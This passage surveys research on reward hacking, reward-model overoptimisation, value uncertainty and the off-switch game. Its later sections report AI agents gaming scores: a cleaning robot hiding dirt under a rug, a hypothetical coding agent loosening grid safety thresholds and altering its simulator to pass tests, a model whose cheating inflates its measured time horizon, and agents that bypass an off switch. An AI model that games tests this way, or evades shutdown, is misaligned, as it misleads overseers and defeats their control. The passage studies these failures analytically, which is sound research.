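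The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. As the recommender optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

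An agent that kept maintenance at 2 would stop at (8, 2). In general, if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy is the true utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is a true gain. But the designer then has to get the agent to preserve attributes that nobody has listed. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the agent pursues it to the end, so an owner who returned when the agent reached (8, 2) and added maintenance to the instructions would avoid the loss.

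Rewards for language models have similar gaps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward for correct final answers doesn't measure the reasoning, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score.

### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true utility of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected proxy utility. The true utility and the proxy are hackable, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

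$$\hat J(\pi)<\hat J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)>J(\pi').$$

An agent could move from one policy to another that scores higher on the proxy but has lower true utility. The factory is hackable because going from (8, 2) to (9.99, 0.01) raises output and lowers true utility.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. An omission can therefore be safe if what it leaves out is minor compared with what remains.

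That safety disappears once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy utility of 1 and a true utility of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability one half has a lower proxy utility, 0.5, but a higher true utility, 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true utility does, or if one of the two functions assigns every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't help.

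Because the definition concerns what could happen, nearly every proxy is hackable, including many that would cause no trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive and proposes a threshold for the true reward, below which reward hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this alternative as requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, a reference way of behaving that people trust to be ordinary. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the reference is leaving the factory at (2, 2), the agent falls below this threshold when maintenance can drop to 0.01, but not when it has to stay at 1 or more.

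### Random errors and their tails

The error in the factory's proxy was systematic. Suppose instead that each option's proxy value is its true utility plus an independent random error. If the true utilities and errors are normally distributed, the formula for shrinking noisy estimates applies, and expected true utility rises in proportion to the proxy value. Selecting harder on the proxy then always increases expected true utility, even if most of the apparent gain is noise.

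With other errors, selecting harder can make things worse. In the following table, true utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has mean 0 and variance 3. In the last column the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution with the same variance.

| Proxy value of the chosen option | Expected true utility, normal error | Expected true utility, heavy-tailed error |
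|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 0.04 |

Up to a proxy value of about 3, the heavy-tailed error is less harmful than the normal error because most of its values are small. Beyond that, true utility under the heavy-tailed error falls back towards the average of all options. With normal errors, the most likely way to reach a proxy value of 100 is a true utility of 25 and an error of 75. With the heavy-tailed error, a single error of about 100 is far more likely than any combination that includes an exceptional true utility, so an option with that score usually has an ordinary true utility.

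An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, so that $e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)$ grows without limit for every positive $t$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove how the error's tail affects an agent that accepts only options whose proxy utility exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error is independent of true utility and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the threshold rises without limit, expected true utility approaches its average over all options. If instead the error's tail falls off fast enough and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

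Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model against a learned reward usually penalise it for moving away from the base policy, which is the model before this training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi(x)$ and $\pi_0(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ under the new policy and the base policy. KL is 0 if the two are identical, and its unit is the nat. Suppose that under the base policy a proxy value above $x$ has probability $1/x^3$ for large $x$. Values above a million then have probability $10^{-18}$ and average 1.5 million. A new policy that raises their probability to $10^{-5}$ and otherwise behaves as before gains 15 in average proxy value. Its KL from the base policy is only about 0.0003. With normally distributed proxy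 values of standard deviation 1, the same KL would allow a gain of at most 0.024.

This policy acts like the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000, so its true utility hardly changes, but its average score is high. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed proxy, with KL divergence as small and average proxy value as high as we like. They don't claim that training would find these policies. Clipping the reward to keep it bounded would rule them out, but it can create a new misspecification. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

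Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed. Each of two open models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found only modest scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring nonsense 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the models were small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible outputs.

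But light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. In one of their examples, true utility is normal with standard deviation 1. Options with a true utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other options have none. The proxy is right on average at every level of true utility and its errors are light-tailed. Yet nearly all the very highest proxy values belong to mediocre options, because only those can be lucky. However hard the agent selects, it can't push expected true utility above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better of the mediocre options need less luck, so it is 1.)

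### Overoptimisation in trained reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true utility changes with optimisation pressure, meaning how far search or training pushes the proxy score above the base policy's. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer it scored higher in each pair. The team trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3-family language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

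They applied pressure in two ways, through best-of-$n$ sampling and through reinforcement learning. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL from the initial model, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy model, among other things. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, so by the fitted formula the gain disappears when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

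Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data up to $n=1{,}000$, where the KL is about 6 nats. They then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats, and it predicted the results accurately. Larger proxy models and more comparison labels gave higher gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 labels gave almost no improvement. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

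Independent normal errors can't explain these results, because they would make the gold score rise with the proxy at every point. Heavy-tailed errors could, but the open models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They suspect that error and utility are dependent, so the outputs a reward model overrates most also tend to be ones people dislike.

The setup leaves out some ways real rewards go wrong, because the gold model is a language model and its labels contain none of the biases or lapses of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measured quality using GPT-4's judgments.

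Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true utilities of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy may have a KL of at most $K$ from the base policy, and it learns about utilities only from $M$ pairwise comparisons. Each response is a suitable answer to any given prompt with probability $p$. The average gain in true utility is then at most

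$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For the first limit, a standard inequality between KL and averages shows that the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimising this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is also where the figure of 0.024 came from. For the second limit, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of the suitable ones, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average.

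More data therefore raises the limit slowly. If every response suited every prompt, 3,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow 5.2. The useful KL budget also grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 nats. A developer who goes well beyond this budget risks overoptimising.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave as many as 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gold scores. It fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data, with both noisy and noiseless labels. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve with learned reward models, though the gold standard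 is again a model. The close fit is a little surprising, because the theory treats the utility of each response as independent, whereas a neural network can learn from one response about similar ones.

### How much information a safe utility function needs

In Aouad and colleagues' model, too little data limits the gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model to argue that too little information about true utility leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.

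A designer gives the agent a proxy utility function over outcomes before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns exactly which policies lead to which outcomes and takes the policy with the highest expected proxy utility. True utility lies between −1 and 1. The paper compares the result with two baselines:

- The best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true utility. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage.
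- A capable agent that maximises a utility function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to suit it.

The paper assumes that the capable agent with an unrelated goal does much worse than the ignorant one, and it treats an average true utility below some threshold between the two as catastrophic. Write $v$ for that threshold. Write $q$ for the uninformed level, which is the average true utility from pursuing the best unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of the result. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent which wanted that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome. If the agent does at least as well as the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

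$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about true utility.

An example shows why. Suppose 1 percent of all outcomes are safe ($q=0.01$). The environment offers one of a million separate menus of outcomes ($p=10^{-6}$), and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will take whatever the proxy ranks highest on the menu it gets. A random ranking would put a safe outcome on top of 1 percent of the menus, but the designer needs one on top of half of them ($v=0.5$). Raising that share from 1 to 50 percent takes about 2.3 bits per menu, so the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits for all million menus.

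That is less than 300 kilobytes. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so collecting this much information would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, roughly eight times the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. This is a lot of labelling, but any company could do it. Other numbers give very different results.

| Uninformed level $q$ | Attainability $p$ | Bits needed when $v=0.5$ |
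|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 9.0 million |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Lowering the uninformed level by a factor of 10,000 only about quadruples the requirement, whereas the requirement changes in direct proportion to the attainability. How strong the claim is depends on both quantities, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

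Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one record in a hundred were safe, fewer than seven bits would be enough to find one. The uninformed level would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for the bracket in the formula to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5. The paper gives no evidence that safe outcomes are that rare.

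The theorem also assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent. If they were, you would learn nothing about a blackout from knowing that one starting a second earlier is bad. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, and a short instruction to avoid blackouts covers a huge number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption. They divide the outcomes into known groups and assume that true utility is the same for every outcome in a group but independent between groups. The same bound then holds, with the attainability of a group replacing that of a single outcome. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, so a group is about as attainable as each of its members, and the bound stays large.

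The size of the bound depends heavily on this argument. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the group's attainability is still one in a million and the bound is 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the bound drops below 4 bits. The real case is probably somewhere between these, and the paper doesn't specify where. Even the relaxed version rules out learning about one group from another, which people and neural networks do constantly. Both versions also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.

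The bound therefore describes precisely how a catastrophe could happen, but is weak evidence that one will. Unlike the factory example, it captures the problem that a designer can correct any single failure once somebody notices it, but there may be too many possible failures to list in advance. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

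A further theorem in the paper is more encouraging. Suppose the agent maximises

$$\lambda\times(\text{expected proxy utility})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P$ is its probability distribution over policies and $P_0$ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. The number $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. At 0 the agent simply follows $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches full maximisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give a higher average true utility than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they actually are. A small $\lambda$ shifts probability towards the policies with higher proxy values, which helps if proxy and true utility are positively correlated among them.

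This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the theorem proves only that a suitable level of optimisation pressure exists. It doesn't show how to find that level, and the gain may be tiny. Methods designed to limit the pressure have to deal with both problems.

### Agents that go for the score

Learned reward models give scores that are wrong by varying amounts. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a flaw that is simple and known in advance. A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells without visible dirt, and the true utility is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

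Osei trained one agent on the sensor alone, with extra rewards for progress, given in the harmless form that Ng and colleagues described. A second agent also lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

| | Sensor only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score (at most 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered to the bin (at most 4) | 0 | 2 |
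| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The agents' sensor scores are the same, so the sensor alone can't be used to tell them apart. Hiding dirt earns about the same as delivering it. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that delivered dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor, against 24 for one that always used the rug. The rug is easier to discover because it takes one action instead of a walk to the bin.

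Osei also proves that in this grid the total gain on the sensor equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised events. A hard limit on penalised events would therefore guarantee a minimum of real cleaning for any given sensor gain. The second agent gained 3 on the sensor, from two deliveries and one penalised event. Since it never covered any dirt, it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece, although the paper says the penalty had removed this behaviour. (The first agent's figures don't quite add up either. Its score of 23 implies a gain of 3, but the paper accounts for 2.)

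The experiment demonstrates the failure clearly, but it used a single layout. The second agent also trained for longer and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The designer had to know about the rug to penalise it, so this approach offers little help against a loophole that nobody has thought of.

Current language-model agents exploit scores on a much larger scale, which has made their abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust, but they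 differ by a factor of about 24 only because the same behaviour is scored differently. An organisation that counted every passed test as a success would greatly overrate the model's ability to do the work honestly.

Such cases show that an agent seeks a high score, but they don't show that it maximises expected utility. Training may simply have reinforced habits that earned points, and we can't tell from a single successful cheat how an agent would trade the size of a payoff against its probability. Osei's sensor-only agent didn't reach the highest possible score on its own proxy, although it could have done so by simply covering every piece of dirt. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training their systems before deployment, and that the systems don't explicitly optimise any objective after that. Some researchers worry that these systems may still behave as if they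 did.

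## Agents that are uncertain about their own utility function

The drone that flew over the hospital was certain that noise didn't matter, so no number of complaints would have changed its route. Its designer could instead have let it treat its utility function as unknown. Such an agent has several candidate utility functions $U_1, U_2, \dots$ with a probability for each, and it averages over the candidates as well as over the outcomes:

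$$EU(a)=\sum_i P(U_i)\sum_s Cr(s)\,U_i(s_a).$$

*Value learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions whose probabilities depend on what it has observed. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess program that doesn't know at first which positions are good and keeps a probability distribution over the possibilities.

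Suppose the drone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the operator minds the noise, which would take 5 off the value of the ridge route. The ridge is then worth 8 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5 and the valley 6, so the drone takes the ridge. A drone that was certain that the noise costs exactly 1.5 would do the same. This holds in general, because we can add up the candidates first:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s Cr(s)\,\bar U(s_a),\qquad \bar U=\sum_i P(U_i)\,U_i.$$

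An agent that can't learn anything more about its utility function therefore behaves as if it were certain that the function is $\bar U$, the average of the candidates.

The uncertainty matters once the agent can learn. If the drone asks the operator before it leaves, it will take the ridge when the noise is fine (worth 8) and the valley when it isn't (worth 6). That averages 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, which is 0.9 more than it expects if it chooses without asking, so it should ask if doing so reduces utility by less than 0.9. A drone that is certain the noise penalty is 1.5 would never ask. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They show that under broad conditions an agent gains expected utility by pausing to refine its values before it acts.

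Complaints now count as evidence too. Suppose the hospital complains with probability 0.5 if the operator would mind the noise, and 0.1 otherwise. After one complaint, the chance that the operator minds rises from 30 to 68 percent. The expected utility of the ridge route falls to 4.6, and the drone switches to the valley.

### The written utility function as evidence

A designer who writes down a utility function also provides evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should interpret this evidence in light of the environment that the designer had in mind. They assume that she tends to write proxies that work well there. If $V(\tilde U,U^*)$ is the true utility of the behaviour that the proxy $\tilde U$ produces in that environment, the probability that she writes $\tilde U$ when her true utility is $U^*$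 is proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\beta\,V(\tilde U,U^*)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing proxies. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the proxy to the true utility.

Suppose the drone's designer tested it in open country, where the ridge was worth 8. She gave lukewarm pizza a utility of 6 rather than 9, and noise a penalty of 0 rather than 5. If lukewarm pizza were really worth 9, her proxy would have sent the drone over the ridge when the valley was better by 1. With $\beta=2$, she would write 6 with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 12 percent, if the true utility were 9, and with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98 percent, if it were 6. If the drone starts with even odds on the two values, it should then assign 89 percent probability to 6.

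The test area had no hospital, so both noise penalties would have produced exactly the same flights, and the designer had no reason to prefer one to the other. Her choice of zero for noise is therefore no evidence about whether she minds it, and the drone should still think there is a 30 percent chance that she does.

Testing the drone in a second place would give the agent more evidence about what the designer wants. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the agent combines them, assuming she wrote each one independently. If our designer also tuned the drone near the hospital and gave noise a penalty of 5 there, the probability that she minds noise would rise from 30 to 96 percent.

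Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has only dirt, grass and targets, so her proxy reward doesn't account for lava, which covers 5 percent of the test maps. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava far better than one that treated the proxy as the true reward, even in a harder version where it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. All methods did worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

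The robot in these tests planned for the worst of a sample of candidate utility functions, rather than maximising their average. If the candidate utilities for lava are spread evenly around 0, their average is 0, and a robot that maximised the average would drive straight through. Planning for the worst case made the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, and the researchers point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

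The method also needs its candidate utilities to include one close to the true utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered only utilities that are weighted sums of measured features. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidate reward functions for which a program can approximate the Bayesian calculation, but somebody still has to choose the set. Both methods rely on a model of how designers make mistakes, and the 2017 model leaves out systematic biases.

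### The scale problem

The drone could average its two candidate utility functions because they differed only on noise. A hot pizza was worth 10 and a lost one 0 under both, which gave them a common scale that candidate utility functions often lack.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to candidate utility function 1, which gives option A a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0. It assigns probability 0.1 to candidate 2, which gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of $k$. The expected utility is then 0.9 for A and $0.1k$ for B, so the agent should choose B if $k$ exceeds 9. But a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so candidate 2 represents the same preferences whether $k$ is 1 or 1,000, and no observation of someone with these preferences would reveal $k$.

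Economists face the same problem when they compare people's preferences. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, we can't tell from Alice's and Bob's utility functions whether her preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as his for beer over vodka.

One response is to rescale every candidate utility function by a fixed rule before averaging. Normalising by range divides each function by the difference between its highest and lowest values across the options, while normalising by variance divides it by the standard deviation of those values. With only A and B available, both rules set $k$ to 1 and the agent chooses A.

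With more options, the rules can disagree. Suppose the drone has ten routes. Candidate 1, which has probability 0.4, scores routes only on quietness, giving 1 to the single quiet route and 0 to the rest. Candidate 2, which has probability 0.6, scores routes only on speed, giving 1 to five of the other routes and 0 to the rest. The table includes a third rule, from *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, which divides each candidate's utilities by the difference between its highest utility and its average utility.

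| Rule | Divisor for quiet | Divisor for speed | Value of the quiet route | Value of a fast route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Best minus average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.20 |

Normalising by variance favours the quiet route. A candidate utility function that gives nearly all options similar values has a small standard deviation, so normalising gives more weight to the one option it rates differently. The other two rules favour a fast route.

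*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance, on the ground that it most plausibly gives every candidate an equal say. But it makes the choice depend on how we count the options. If the map lists the quiet route as five slightly different routes, both candidates have the same standard deviation and the drone picks a fast route. Normalising by range ignores such duplicates, but a single extreme option can distort it. Add to the original A and B an option C that candidate 1 values at −19 and candidate 2 at 0. Candidate 1 now has a range of 20, so A's advantage on that candidate shrinks from 1 to 0.05. With $k=1$, A gains 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 from candidate 1 while B gains 0.1 from candidate 2, and the agent switches from A to B because of an option it would never take. (Variance gives the same reversal here.)

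For an agent that serves one person, a better solution is to find two outcomes whose difference in utility is the same under every candidate utility function, as with the hot and lost pizzas. The designer then has to justify only that one comparison. This isn't always possible, particularly if the candidates are different moral theories. A candidate that only ranks outcomes, without specifying how far apart they are, can't be included in an average.

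### The off-switch game

An agent that can defer to someone who knows the true utility may not need to compare the candidates itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the simplest case. An agent is considering an action whose utility $U$ to a person is known to the person but not to the agent. The agent wants to maximise that person's utility, and it moves first:

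1. It can act at once, which disables or bypasses the off switch and yields $U$.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the person is perfectly informed and rational. She lets the agent go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative, so waiting yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, that is at least as much as acting yields and at least as much as switching off yields. The same must be true on average:

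$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It avoids the losses from acting when $U$ is negative and keeps the gains that switching off would give up when $U$ is positive. If both signs have positive probability, deferring is strictly better than either.

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a utility of 0. Deferring has an expected utility of 6, because the person stops the action whenever it is bad.

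The proof doesn't require the agent to know how its candidate utility functions are scaled relative to each other. In the example with A and B, a person who knows which candidate is right picks A in 90 percent of cases and B in the rest. Deferring to her is worth $0.9+0.1k$, which for every positive $k$ is more than the 0.9 from always choosing A or the $0.1k$ from always choosing B. The scale does matter if she makes mistakes or charges for her time.

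Waiting for the person's decision benefits the agent only if that decision depends on $U$. If lightning switched the agent off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which can't exceed the value of the better option between acting and switching off. An agent that models the person as a chance node with fixed odds therefore has no reason to leave her the switch.

### People who make mistakes

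Now suppose the person makes the right decision with probability $q$, whichever sign $U$ has. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6q\times 10-0.4(1-q)\times 10=10q-4,$$

which beats acting when $q$ exceeds 0.6. In general, if the agent gives +10 a probability $p$ of at least one half, it should defer when $q$ exceeds $p$. In other words, it should defer to anyone who is more likely than itself to be right.

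| Agent's probability of +10 | Acting | Deferring when $q$ = 0.95 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | defer |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | act |

An agent that is 99 percent sure of +10 defers only if $q$ exceeds 0.99. If the real probability is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.95, the agent acts and gets 2 on average, whereas deferring would have given 5.5. The agent reasons correctly and wants to maximise the person's utility, but it fails because it is overconfident about what that utility is.

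Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The person lets the agent go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

Here a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta=5$, she is right 88 percent of the time about an action worth +10 or −10, but only 55 percent of the time about one worth +1 or −1. If the agent's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, deferring beats the better of the other two moves by

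$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large if the agent is uncertain and the person's decisions respond strongly to $U$. The second is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. It can be right not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

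An agent that is too uncertain can defer when it would do better to act. An agent that gives +10 and −10 equal probability will defer to a person who is right 70 percent of the time. If the true probability of +10 is 0.9, deferring has an expected utility of 6, compared with 8 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in their simulations that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that forcing it to defer loses more utility when it has more actions to choose from.

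Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal beliefs and the shape of $\pi$. They represent a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has her utility function reversed. Since there are only two choices, this covers every pattern of mistakes. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities that the action is good or bad, $e_+$ and $e_-$ its average utility in each case, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the person's chances of judging each case correctly. Deferring is worth

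$$p_+r_+e_+ + p_-(1-r_-)e_-.$$

(The theorem as printed has $r_-$ in place of $1-r_-$, but the proof has the correct version.) Subtracting the value of acting, $p_+e_++p_-e_-$, shows that deferring is better than acting when

$$p_-r_-|e_-|>p_+(1-r_+)e_+.$$

The losses that the person prevents have to exceed the gains that she blocks by mistake.

In this version, a person's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. The person approves every good action and stops 90 percent of the disastrous ones, so she is right 99.9 percent of the time. Deferring to her is still worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent should switch itself off. If she stopped 95 percent of the disasters, deferring would be worth 0.49.

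### Costly questions and options nobody can compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that reversing someone's utility function is an odd way to model human error. They also object that the agent in the 2017 game never learns what the person prefers. In their version, the person sends the agent a list of comparisons, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The agent fits a probability distribution over utility functions to these comparisons, then adopts a new option, keeps the existing one or defers to the person.

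The main conclusions of the 2016 paper still hold. If the person is rational, the agent never does worse by deferring to her. If she sometimes misjudges options that are close in value, the agent defers only if it is uncertain about her utility. That uncertainty may not be enough, because the agent still has to weigh what it could learn from her against her mistakes.

The result for rational people changes if communicating carries a penalty. An agent that is certain of the person's utility expects to learn nothing from her, so any penalty stops it from deferring, even if she never makes a mistake. A nearly certain agent expects to gain little by deferring. In the example with +10 and −10, deferring to a perfect judge gains 4 if the agent's probability of +10 is 0.6, but only 0.1 if it is 0.99. If the penalty for a question is 0.2, the agent at 0.99 acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues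 also point out that comparisons don't give utility an absolute scale, so the designer has to set the penalty relative to the person's own utilities. This is the scale problem again, and it can determine whether the agent asks.

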